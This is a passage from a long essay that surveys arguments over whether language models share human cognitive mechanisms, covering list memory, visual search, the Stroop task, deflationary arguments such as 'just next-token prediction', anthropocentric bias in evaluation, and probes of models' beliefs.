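Models and people may still favor the first and last words of a list for different reasons. People remember the first words because they rehearse them while the list goes on, and the last words because these are still in short-term memory when it ends. In 1966 Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz had people count for a while before recalling a list. The advantage of the last words disappeared, but that of the first words remained. A transformer does not rehearse, and the whole list stays in its input. The first tokens may have an advantage because they affect the processing of every later token. To find out whether the causes are the same, researchers would have to run a similar test on the model, perhaps by adding unrelated text after the list, and see whether it also loses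 only the advantage of the last words.

When people recall one word, its neighbours also come to mind, especially the next one. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) relates this to components in transformers that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. This copying could produce the forward half of the human pattern without any memory of the surrounding context. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) therefore distinguishes a preference for the very next token, as in reciting a list in order, from a broader tendency to recall neighbours.

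Sripada's last example is visual search. People find a green L among red Ls almost at once, however many red Ls there are. If the display mixes red Ls with green Ts, neither colour nor shape alone identifies the target, and the search takes longer with each added letter. The standard explanation is that people have to inspect items one at a time to combine colour with shape. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) gave four models pictures with 4 to 50 distracting items. The models always found a green circle among red ones. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, their accuracy was about 90 per cent with five items and dropped substantially as items were added. People make similar mistakes when they have to answer too fast to search item by item.

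Other studies have found both closer matches and clear mismatches. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (Burden, Prunty and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with 90 people on pictures of shaded spheres. People tend to assume that light comes from above, so a sphere lit from below stands out to them. GPT-4o showed the same subtle pattern, locating a sphere lit from below 73 per cent of the time and one lit from above 55 per cent of the time. Llama 3.2 90B did not show this pattern.

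*Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) uses the length of reasoning traces as a rough stand-in for search time. GPT-5.5's traces, like people's search times, grew with the number of items only when the target was defined by a combination of features. But people's search time rises by 9.2 milliseconds per item when the target is present and 25.7 when it is absent, because they have to check every item before giving up. GPT-5.5 showed the reverse, using 4.98 extra tokens per item when the target was present and 2.94 when it was absent. People also spot a tilted bar among vertical ones immediately, so they should easily notice when there isn't one. When there was no tilted bar, Claude Opus 4.8 answered correctly in 51 of 100 trials, which is no better than guessing.

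### The Stroop task

In the Stroop task, which dates from 1935, people see a word such as "red" printed in blue ink and have to name the ink color. Reading is the stronger habit, so they are slower and make more mistakes than when the word and ink agree. They do better on a conflicting word if the previous one also conflicted. Psychologists call this conflict adaptation and often explain it as a temporary increase in mental control.

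Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, showed 13 open models pictures of two colour words and asked for the ink colour of each. The two words never shared a colour, so repetition couldn't help. When the second word named a different colour from its ink, 12 of the 13 models assigned the correct answer a higher probability if the first word had also conflicted with its ink. Qwen2.5 VL 72B showed the opposite pattern, but it answered every item correctly, so the task may have been too easy for it.

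Hu then found a group of internal features in a smaller model, InternVL 3.5 4B, that were more active on the second conflict in a row. Setting them to zero increased how often the model read the word instead of naming the ink, from 17.5 to 59.2 per cent after a matching word and from 2.5 to 20.8 per cent after a conflicting one. Results hardly changed on trials where the word and ink agreed.

This is stronger evidence than a match in scores because it shows that the features help to produce the right answer, but it doesn't show that they detect conflict. When word and ink agree, reading the word gives the right answer anyway, so damaging anything the model needs for naming ink would not affect those trials. Hu also points out that a conflicting first word may make the instructions clearer. A model that has just seen "red" in blue ink has an example of what the task requires, so it might do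 better on the next word without any mental control.

Sripada describes a text version from his own laboratory. The model receives a rule to swap red and blue, followed by the prompt "The crayon is red, so you say the crayon is", for which the habitual answer is "red". His group tested Gemma 2B, a small model trained only on prediction, and found several of the effects known in humans. Making the rule longer, which would also burden a person, hurt performance only when the rule conflicted with habit. If the results hold up, they support his claim that training on prediction alone can produce a conflict between habit and instruction.

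### Why people and models might converge

Sripada borrows one reason from the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Dan Yamins, who argue that harder tasks leave fewer workable solutions. A monkey, a person and a neural network could learn to tell ten kinds of object apart by quite different methods. With a million kinds, most of those methods would fail, and the remaining ones would be more alike. As a simplified example, if there were 1,024 possible methods and each new demand ruled out half of those left, only one would remain after ten demands.

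Some task demands don't narrow down the procedures a system could use. Bubble sort and merge sort can both put any list in order, so requiring a system to sort more lists rules out neither. A time limit can rule out bubble sort, because it can need about 500 billion comparisons to sort a million items, while merge sort needs only about 19 million. Hard tasks therefore push two systems towards the same procedure only if the systems also face similar limits, and people and models have very different amounts of memory and training data. The strongest models handle centre-embedded sentences easily, as one would expect if they had solved the same problem as people under looser limits.

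In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks' representations, the patterns of activity that encode their inputs, become more alike as the networks grow and learn more tasks, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, since a photograph of a dog and a sentence about it both reflect the same underlying world. Researchers compare two networks by checking whether items with similar representations in one also have similar representations in the other. Sripada reports that larger models also tend to match human brain activity better. However, two systems could group things in the same way and still reason about them differently, just as two chess players can agree on which positions are alike but choose their moves by different methods. Sentence tests by Amouyal and colleagues give mixed support to the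 idea that larger models are more humanlike. Larger models were more similar to people in which types of sentence were hardest for them, but the strongest models no longer showed some of the human difficulties.

Sripada adds that people and transformers may share a basic design. Psychologists such as Allen Newell and John Anderson modelled the mind as a production system, which combines a record of the current state with a large set of if-then rules. A tea-making robot built this way has rules such as "if the kettle is empty, fill it" and "if the water is cold, boil it", so it can boil the water again if somebody drops ice into the kettle. A transformer passes a running state from layer to layer, and each layer adds something that depends on what is already there. Sripada sees these additions as if-then rules that apply by degrees. He acknowledges that engineers built the running state in,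 so it is no evidence of what prediction produces, but he says they reinvented the psychologists' idea without knowing of it. However, according to a University of Michigan article about Sripada and Richard Lewis, his co-author on a longer version of the argument, many of the core ideas in AI came out of cognitive science. Any such borrowing by the engineers would make the resemblance weaker evidence about intelligence in general.

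The argument depends on models and people having been shaped independently. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a feature of human cognition probably reflects a general principle if it also emerges in systems "shaped by different pressures". But models learn from human writing, and Jake Russin, a researcher at Brown University, points out in The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* (2026) that this training rewards them for mimicking human thought. So when a model behaves like a person, it is hard to tell shared principles from imitation. For example, writers avoid deeply embedded clauses because readers can't follow them, and a model trained on their text would give such sentences a low probability even if its memory were unlimited. Imitation is a less convincing explanation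 for visual search, since it is hard to see what text would teach a model to overlook a green L.

### Mismatches and the letters in "strawberry"

Sripada told Carroll that he was deliberately focusing on the similarities, which need to be weighed against the differences. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) surveys research on language and planning and concludes that models tend to process language differently from people. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) examines how people and models respond to repeated words and also reports differences in processing. It concerns the same contrast between automatic and deliberate thought that Sripada emphasises. Sripada himself estimates that a child learns a language from about 100 million tokens, while a model needs 100 to 300 billion, or 1,000 to 3,000 times as many. He replies that two minds can end up alike even if one took much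 longer to develop. That may be true, but the gap still makes it less likely that people and models learn in the same way.

Carroll had long been impressed by a different mismatch, the failure of models to count the Rs in "strawberry". Sripada answers that models receive tokens, not letters. This explains well why they lacked the information. Someone who had heard the word but never learned to read couldn't count its Rs either, and nobody would call her reasoning alien. But she would probably say she didn't know, whereas models confidently gave a wrong number, which tokens don't explain. One way to test the explanation is to put spaces between the letters, which usually gives each letter its own token. If a model still miscounts, it must have some other problem.

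Carroll also mentioned a puzzle in which someone wants his car washed at a place 500 feet away and asks whether to walk or drive. Models tended to recommend walking, although the car has to be there. Tokenization can't explain this mistake, but Sripada said he had been about to give the same answer and suggested that people might make the mistake too. Someone arguing this way may count shared errors as evidence of likeness and explain the others away.

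The reply about tokens in the "strawberry" case also implies a difference, since people and models start from different inputs. Sripada thinks this difference doesn't matter because handling individual letters isn't one of the mind's core principles. He counts list memory, visual search and word-by-word reading as core because cognitive scientists have long studied them. By that standard, GPT-5.5's reversed search pattern and GPT-5's ease with centre-embedded sentences are also mismatches in core principles.

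## The view that the resemblance is only in the output

Mismatches like these are to be expected if models resemble people only in their output. Many critics of functional similarity arguments hold this view, but for different reasons. Some appeal to logic, some to how models came to behave as they do, some to a mathematical proof about learning, and some to the task developers train models to perform. A reader could reject three of these arguments and still accept the fourth.

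### Different mechanisms with the same output

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been reacting to slight movements people made when he reached the right number. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell treats Hans as a cautionary tale for the study of AI, which she calls an "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms.

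Spectators who concluded that Hans could add made much the same mistake that Da Pelo and colleagues, writing about Centaur, call the ascription fallacy. In their account, people first infer a human mechanism from human-level results, then use theories of human cognition to explain what the machine does. A psychologist might say that a model lost track of an instruction because its working memory was full, although nobody had shown that it had a working memory that could fill up. Comparisons with brain scans can lead to the same mistake. A model's internal activity can correlate with a person's brain activity because both received the same sentences and faced the same task, even if they processed the sentences differently.

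Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, set out the logic of such inferences in research that compares neural networks with brains. The reasoning often looks like this:

1. If a model matches human behaviour or brain data, it does what people do.
2. This model matches the data.
3. So this model does what people do.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the first two steps must accept the third. But Guest and Martin doubt that researchers really believe step 1. An image-recognition network can match people's labels for ordinary photographs and still classify a panda as a gibbon after changes to the picture that people can't see. In that respect, it doesn't do what people do. By step 1, it would follow that the network never matched the human data. Researchers don't draw that conclusion. They say the network needs better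 training or an extra mechanism, which means they apply step 1 only when a model succeeds.

They do believe the converse, that a model will match the data if it does what people do. But step 3 doesn't follow from this. Rain makes a street wet, but a street may also be wet because someone has cleaned it. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin illustrate it with two mantelpiece clocks that look the same and keep the same time, one clockwork and the other digital. Opening the clockwork clock won't show anyone how the digital one works, and a person reasoning by analogy might wrongly conclude that the digital clock needs winding.

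Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, in *Modern Alchemy*, make a related point using the history of porcelain. European manufacturers spent centuries trying to copy Chinese porcelain, and in 1794 Josiah Spode produced bone china, which owes its whiteness and translucency partly to ash from cattle bones. It had the look buyers wanted, but no one could learn from Spode's recipe how the potters of Jingdezhen made theirs. According to Guest and colleagues, scientists who rely on correlations treat the mind like porcelain, as a substance to match property by property. Many of these scientists also think the mind is a kind of computer, and matching a computer's outward properties is a poor way to discover its program.

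Models can match people closely and still do something different. Lappin reports an example in which Jang and colleagues asked people and several models to rate how natural sentences sounded. When the sentences appeared alone, the ratings of the three best models had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 with people's. Earlier experiments had found that people rate bad sentences higher and good ones lower after reading a passage of text. A picture had little or no such effect on people, but it did on models. People seem to set the picture aside when they judge a sentence, while a model processes the two together. The correlations for sentences alone could not show this difference.

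Scientists affirm the consequent all the time, and they could hardly work otherwise. *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware* describes cognitive neuroscience as inference to the best explanation, and Chen and colleagues argue this way too. Guest and Martin acknowledge that such reasoning has the same logical form as the fallacy, but say it works only if the candidates include a good explanation. They suspect that research on neural networks and brains may not have one yet.

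How strongly a match supports a shared mechanism depends on how likely the match would have been without one:

odds after the match = odds before × (probability of the match if the mechanism is shared ÷ probability of the match if it is not)

Suppose the odds of a shared mechanism start at 1 to 10, and a shared mechanism would certainly produce matching outputs. If the outputs had a 50 per cent chance of matching without a shared mechanism, a match raises the odds only to 1 to 5. If they had a 1 per cent chance, it raises the odds to 10 to 1. Correct answers to ordinary sums are closer to the 50 per cent case, and a peculiar shared error is closer to the 1 per cent case.

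Researchers can also do what Pfungst did and look for a test where rival explanations predict different results. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review several such tests of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe. In one standard puzzle, a person finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 solved this puzzle, but when the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, the model failed to recognise that the person would now know about the popcorn. It seemed to have learned the puzzle without learning to track beliefs. But Pi and colleagues later found that many errors of this kind disappeared when the text spelled out that someone looking at a transparent bag can see its contents. At least some of the time, the model apparently failed because it lacked this fact.

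*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) compares such failures with human ones. People readily answer "two" when someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the story is about Noah. Psychologists infer from this that people skim familiar questions, not that they can't understand questions at all.

Da Pelo and colleagues want evidence about mechanisms as well as behaviour, and they propose a way to score it. S is the weighted share of the mechanisms in a chosen theory of human cognition that a model implements. G is the breadth of its abilities, and M is how well its accuracy, errors and timing match those of people. All three run from 0 to 1, and with the default weights the plausibility score comes to roughly

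0.5 S + 0.25 G + 0.25 M

A model with perfect breadth, a perfect match and none of the human mechanisms would score about 0.5. That is surprisingly high, since Da Pelo and colleagues say that good performance should not make up for missing mechanisms. A larger problem is that S requires a correct theory of how people think. Guest and Martin point out that researchers don't yet agree on the brain's mechanisms, which the research is supposed to discover. This makes it hard to show whether a model shares them.

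The comparison between the two clocks also limits the argument. The digital clock tells the time without a mainspring, and a model could likewise reason without the human mechanism. Da Pelo and colleagues would still object, because they count attributing human competence to a model as part of the fallacy. To support that objection, they need a separate argument that the competence requires the human mechanism.

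### Behaviour that a model learned from people

A person who writes "wait, that can't be right" has usually noticed a mistake. A model trained on thousands of such remarks will tend to produce them in suitable places, whether or not it notices anything. Sceptics therefore say that the usual signs of a mental capacity lose their value as evidence when a system has learned them from people who have the capacity.

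Philosophers developed two versions of this argument about sentience and consciousness, not about reasoning or belief. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch's *What Has Feelings?* (2023) describes what is now called the gaming problem. Scientists look for pain in animals through behaviour, such as an octopus tending its wound. Unlike an octopus, a language model has trained on a great many human descriptions of pain, so it can meet our criteria for pain without feeling any. "Gaming" in this sense doesn't require an intention to deceive.

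Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober (2024), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness*, compare such systems with mimicry in nature. A hoverfly has a wasp's yellow and black stripes but no sting. Its ancestors survived more often because they looked like wasps. Once we know that an animal has stripes because they resemble a wasp's, we can no longer infer from them that it has a sting. Schwitzgebel and Pober would presume that aliens who behaved as intelligently as we do were conscious, since it would be strange luck if only humans were. They do not presume this of machines that engineers designed to imitate the outward signs of human consciousness. Such a machine might be conscious, but showing it would take other evidence. If they are right, the alien answering questions by radio that Chen and colleagues used to defend language models is a poor comparison.

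Suppose a sign appears 90 per cent of the time when the capacity is present. If it appears 5 per cent of the time when the capacity is absent, seeing it multiplies the odds that the capacity is present by 18. If a trained imitator without the capacity would show it 80 per cent of the time, seeing it multiplies those odds by only about 1.1.

Shared behaviour is better evidence of a shared mental state when two species are related, as the philosopher Elliott Sober argues in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds* (2000). Suppose people and chimpanzees behave alike in some way, and in people a certain mental state causes the behaviour. Both species may have inherited that state from a common ancestor, or chimpanzees may have evolved a different cause of the same behaviour. The first explanation needs one evolutionary change and the second needs at least two, so the first is the better guess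 if nothing else favours either. A language model shares no ancestor with us. Human text connects it to us, but text passes on only what the mechanism behind our behaviour produced, whereas genes pass on instructions for building that mechanism.

Fluent conversation used to be good evidence of thought. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue that language models have changed this. They coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind in humanlike text without sufficient evidence of one, much as people see faces in clouds. Cappelen and Dever had contrasted current models with ELIZA, which people soon saw through. Freire and colleagues answer that better performance could make the old illusion stronger, though they don't claim that it is always wrong to attribute a mental capacity to a machine.

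Sometimes, however, the best way to imitate a capacity is to acquire it. A hoverfly can pass for a wasp with stripes alone because birds don't check for a sting. Imitating someone who can add is more demanding. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a system could reproduce people's sums by storing every answer or by learning to carry digits. Learning to carry takes far less storage and also works for four-digit numbers. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, similarly argue that because people write to persuade, explain or apologise, a model that inferred the writer's aim could predict the next words better than one that didn't.

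Grzankowski and colleagues call arguments from the causes of a model's behaviour the "etiological strategy". They object that sceptics who use it tend to assume what they need to prove. Like a model, a child learns long division by copying examples. Her lessons explain her correct answers, but they do so by giving her the ability to divide. To explain away a model's answers, a sceptic has to show that training produced them without producing the corresponding ability.

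It is easier to show that the resemblance is only in the output for some capacities than for others. A system could describe pain perfectly without anyone being in pain, so the signs of a feeling can easily occur without the feeling. But a system that adds any two numbers correctly is already doing most of what we mean by adding. Anyone who extends the gaming and mimicry arguments to reasoning should therefore distinguish the signs of reasoning from success at problems that require it. Imitation easily explains why a model writes "let me check that", but not how one proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Reasoning models also learn from rewards for correct answers, not only from copying people.

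### A theorem about learning to be humanlike

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that creating a system with humanlike cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the work required grows too fast to be feasible as the problem gets bigger. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps takes a million, but one that takes 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys", and that we distort our picture of human thinking when we take them for more. They don't reject the idea that thinking is a kind of computation, and they want researchers to use AI to build theories of human thinking.

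Their theorem concerns a problem they call AI-by-Learning. A learner receives examples of situations paired with what people did in them. It must then find a program A, no longer than a set length, whose response to a new situation s is humanlike slightly more often than a random guess:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of possible responses, Bₛ is the set of humanlike responses in situation s, and n measures the size of the situation. If 10 out of 1,000 possible responses are humanlike, a random guess succeeds 1 per cent of the time. The margin ε(n) can be as small as 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², a success rate of 1.01 per cent would be enough. The learner may fail on most attempts, provided its chance of success, like the margin, doesn't shrink too fast as n grows. A proof that no fast learner can meet such a low standard would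 be a very strong result.

The proof starts from Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be NP-hard. The input is a random sample of bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does appreciably better than chance, and the task is to find out which. Suppose someone had a fast learner for AI-by-Learning and gave it the strings as situations and the labels as human behaviour. If a perfect program existed, the learner would find one that beat chance. If none existed, it would fail, and a test on fresh samples would show which had happened. A fast learner would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so no such learner can exist if, as most computer scientists assume, NP-hard problems have no fast solutions.

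Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objects to the step in the intractability proof where strings of bits stand in for human situations. A learner that works on human behaviour need not work on anything else. Human behaviour is highly structured; a person playing chess makes legal moves, for example. Natural images are also far from random arrangements of dots. The proof does show that no fast learner can succeed whatever the examples are and wherever they come from. But computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions can't be learned, and this doesn't establish anything about people in particular.

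Guerzhoy also shows that every step of the proof still holds if human behaviour is replaced with the labels of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image-recognition systems. The proof would then imply that no system can feasibly learn to label those photographs, but neural networks have labelled them well since 2012.

Restricting the proof to human behaviour might repair it, but would require a precise mathematical definition of "humanlike", which nobody has. The proof would also have to account for inductive biases, which make some patterns easier for a learning method to find than others. Convolutional networks, for instance, are easy to train on photographs because their design suits natural images. A bias that suited human behaviour might make an otherwise intractable search feasible.

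Another possible repair relies on people's ability to carry out algorithms whose results are very hard to predict. Guerzhoy answers that people mostly need pen and paper for this, and that the learner's task may become much easier if the training data include their written steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a coded message, no learner could succeed, but that would tell us little about cognition.

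Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that machines can't learn humanlike cognition. The objection seems decisive against the proof in its current form. Even a repaired theorem would concern human behaviour as a whole, so a system that couldn't match all of that behaviour might still have learned to add or to follow an argument.

### "Just" predicting the next token

The most familiar sceptical argument is probably that a language model is just predicting the next token. In his writing on AI, Scott Aaronson popularised the name "justaism" for arguments of this kind. Hussain and colleagues examine two of them, "it's just a next-token predictor" and "it's just a machine".

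Pretraining does consist of predicting tokens. The error that it reduces, called the loss, is the sum of

−log P(correct token)

over the training text. The loss depends only on the probabilities the model assigns, not on how it arrives at them. Two models that assigned the same probabilities would have the same loss even if one had memorised phrases and the other had worked out what the text was about. The training task no more determines the model's procedure than an instruction to sort a list determines whether to use bubble sort or merge sort. When the text is "348 + 275 =", one way to predict what comes next is to add the numbers, and a system that does this is both predicting and adding. Someone who infers that it is only predicting commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

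Assuming from the training task that a system's mechanism is trivial is a mistake similar to the ascription fallacy, in which people see humanlike answers and assume a human mechanism. In both cases, people infer how a system works from a description of what it achieves.

Hussain and colleagues ridicule the argument that a system trained to predict the next token can't think. Applied to people, the same argument would make them "next-child producers", because evolution favoured whatever helped their ancestors reproduce, yet evolution led to planning, curiosity and mathematics. Hussain and colleagues admit that the comparison is imperfect. Our ancestors lived in surroundings that may have been richer than any collection of text, and they competed for resources, so evolution may have favoured thinking in ways that token prediction does not. An argument based on those differences would be a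 real one, but it wouldn't depend on the simplicity of the objective. Keller and Eisenmann also attribute the original argument to misconceptions about optimization, the process of adjusting a system until it scores well on some measure. And anyone who thinks, as Sripada does, that brains also rely on prediction can't treat prediction as incompatible with thought.

"It's just a machine" is true by definition if the speaker uses "cognition" to mean something only humans have. Biologists once reserved many abilities for humans in this way and learned more about animals when they stopped. A more moderate sceptic asks for especially strong evidence because people are too quick to see minds in machines. Hussain and colleagues reply that people also have a long record of overrating their own uniqueness, so a general warning about bias also applies to those who deny that machines have minds. The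 view that cognition requires a living body is a substantive reason to deny it to machines, but calling them "just" machines adds no such reason.

A better deflationary argument names a capacity, says what it requires and gives evidence that the model lacks it. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller did at least part of this in 2020 by arguing that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, because nothing in the text connects the words to the world. They may be wrong, but they identify what is missing and why token prediction wouldn't supply it. The claim that a model has merely memorised its answers needs similar support: Hussain and colleagues ask for evidence of how much the model relied on memory, and for a reason to think that relying on memory rules out cognition, since people also do so on tests of reasoning.

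The training task can be useful in such an argument if it leads to a testable prediction. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter. They gave GPT-4 messages in a simple cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model decoded 51 per cent of the messages when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. Someone who applied the rule letter by letter would do about equally well on both. GPT-4 did decode some of the unlikely sentences, so it wasn't only guessing what people usually write, but its training task had clearly affected how it handled the cipher.

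## The view that each capacity must be judged separately

GPT-4's uneven record on the cipher is hard to sum up as a yes or a no, and some philosophers think the same is true of language models in general. A model could resemble people closely in its grasp of grammar, loosely in belief, and not at all in memory of past events. Millière and Buckner assess the capacities separately in their survey. They find good evidence that models track grammatical structure, describe the evidence on reasoning as mixed, and report an emerging consensus that current models are unlikely to be conscious.

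Proponents of this view begin by clarifying what a psychological term means. In 2019 Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina advised researchers to take care when applying rich psychological terms such as "understanding" to machines. Suppose a company says that its model understands contracts. The company might mean that the model correctly answers questions about what a contract says, or that it grasps what signing one would commit a person to. A high score on questions about the text is evidence for the first claim but doesn't settle the second.

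Which evidence counts toward a capacity depends on the theory of what the word for it means. One example is whether "Paris" in a model's answer refers to the city. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, a name refers through a chain of speakers that leads back to whoever first gave it, so people can use a name successfully while knowing almost nothing about its bearer. A model trained on human text might belong to such a chain, in which case its knowledge of geography would be irrelevant to whether it refers. But Kripke also required each new speaker to intend to use the name as the previous one did. Anyone who accepts that requirement has to find out whether models have intentions, or whether something in their design can serve the same function.

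Millière and Buckner only then turn to tests, which should cover a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" may be keeping track of whether the subject is singular or plural. To check, researchers train a probe, a small separate program, to detect this property in the model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not be using it. In an earlier paper, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With the right instruments, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would say that the pond represents the word.

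Researchers therefore also test for causation by erasing the information about grammatical number and seeing whether the model starts getting its verbs wrong. They can also examine the mistakes the model makes. If it writes "is" after a plural subject because it has misrepresented the subject, the probe should read "singular" then, and changing the internal state to "plural" should correct the verb.

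### Standards that are unfair to models

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two ways of holding models to a human standard without good reason. "Auxiliary oversight" is assuming that a model that fails a test must lack the capacity. "Mechanistic chauvinism" is assuming that a model's successful method can't show real competence if people do the task differently.

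An experiment by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank shows that a test can hide an ability. A model's grammar can be tested by showing it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asking for the number of the better sentence, or by comparing the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. Hu and Frank found that comparing probabilities often gave better results. Judging a sentence and reporting the verdict as a number is a separate skill from using grammar, and a four-year-old who speaks grammatically may also lack it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, mentions a similar case in which a model without post-training can't answer a test about false beliefs in the required format, but may still give the right completion a higher probability.

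Comparisons between AI systems and people can go wrong when the two are tested under different conditions. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he put a few worked examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any tested on people.

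Bias may also come from an inflated idea of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for judging other creatures against such an idea. For example, a critic might demand near-perfect grammar from a network but dismiss people's mistakes as tiredness or distraction.

However, anyone can blame a failure on something other than a missing ability. Researchers have argued about this over letter puzzles. If ABC changes to ABE, then MNO should change to MNQ, because the last letter moves two places along. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models solved such puzzles as well as people or better. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did much worse. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool such as a program they can run. People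 have to count too, though they can look back at the shuffled alphabet.

Webb's excuse is good only if it makes a testable prediction. If a model is bad at counting but good at analogies, it should recover once it has a counting tool, and it should still do well on unfamiliar puzzles that need no counting. Millière and Buckner hold explanations of human error to the same standard, and note that psychologists often fail to meet it.

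Millière and Rathkopf argue against mechanistic chauvinism by imagining a model that has learned a general method of addition different from the one people use. They consider this model competent because it can add numbers it has never seen, unlike a model that only looks up memorised sums. They judge a method by how general and flexible it is, and would treat its resemblance to ours as irrelevant.

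Correct answers, including to new questions, are a sensible standard for addition but may not be for every capacity. A woman who reconstructed her childhood from old diaries could answer any question about it, including new ones, and we would still hesitate to say that she remembered it. Remembering seems to require a trace left by the past event itself. If so, it is not chauvinism to ask how a system gets its answers, because that is part of what "remembering" means.

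### Four conditions for belief

People often say that a chatbot "thinks" Paris is in France. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what would have to be true inside a model for such talk to be useful. An economist can find out which of two events a person considers more likely by offering her a dollar if one of them happens and letting her choose which. This doesn't work on a model, which can't receive the dollar and might not care about it. But researchers can inspect and alter a model's internal states far more easily than a person's. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false, and set four conditions for calling it belief-like:

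| Condition | What the internal state must do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Be mostly right about things the model should know | It marks "Paris is in France" as false |
| Coherence | Fit together logically and survive rewording | It marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true |
| Uniformity | Be readable by the same method on any subject | A method that works for cities fails for numbers |
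| Use | Help to determine what the model writes | Altering it leaves the model's answers unchanged |

Each condition is a matter of degree. For example, if a model's state assigns "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, perfect coherence requires it to assign 0.1 to "Paris is not in France", but even people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent.

Accuracy isn't enough, because researchers can only test it on uncontroversial statements. Among these, the true ones are usually easy to verify online and widely accepted, so a probe that seems to detect truth may be detecting one of those properties. Coherence has the same weakness, since the statements that most Westerners accept could also fit together well. To test for use, researchers have to intervene on the model's internal state. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone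 going out in the rain. If researchers pushed its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should start recommending the newspaper.

Uniformity is the oddest of the four conditions. Herrmann and Levinstein say they include it because it makes beliefs easier to find. A model that stored its opinions about cities and numbers in quite different ways would do badly on uniformity even if every opinion was accurate and guided its answers. Human brains might do badly on it too. Failing this condition is therefore a much stronger reason to distrust a particular measuring method than to deny that the model has beliefs.

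### Statements with "not" in them

The two philosophers had arrived at these conditions after testing probes that other researchers had presented as ways of reading a model's beliefs. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), they trained probes on Meta's LLaMA 30b using true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. On a new topic, scientific facts, the probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent when the statements were negated, for example by changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

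Guessing would have given about 50 per cent accuracy. Reversing every verdict would have given 59 to 63, so the probes were detecting a real pattern, but one that tended to produce wrong verdicts. They may have detected whether a sentence was about a familiar pairing, such as the earth and the sun, and ignored the "not". Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

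Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failures of truth probes more to the model than to the probes. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations, counting a probe as successful if it ranked a random true statement above a random false one more than half the time. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Simple probes did about as well as complicated ones on the stronger models. The bar for success was low, but the trend suggests that more capable models represent truth more coherently.

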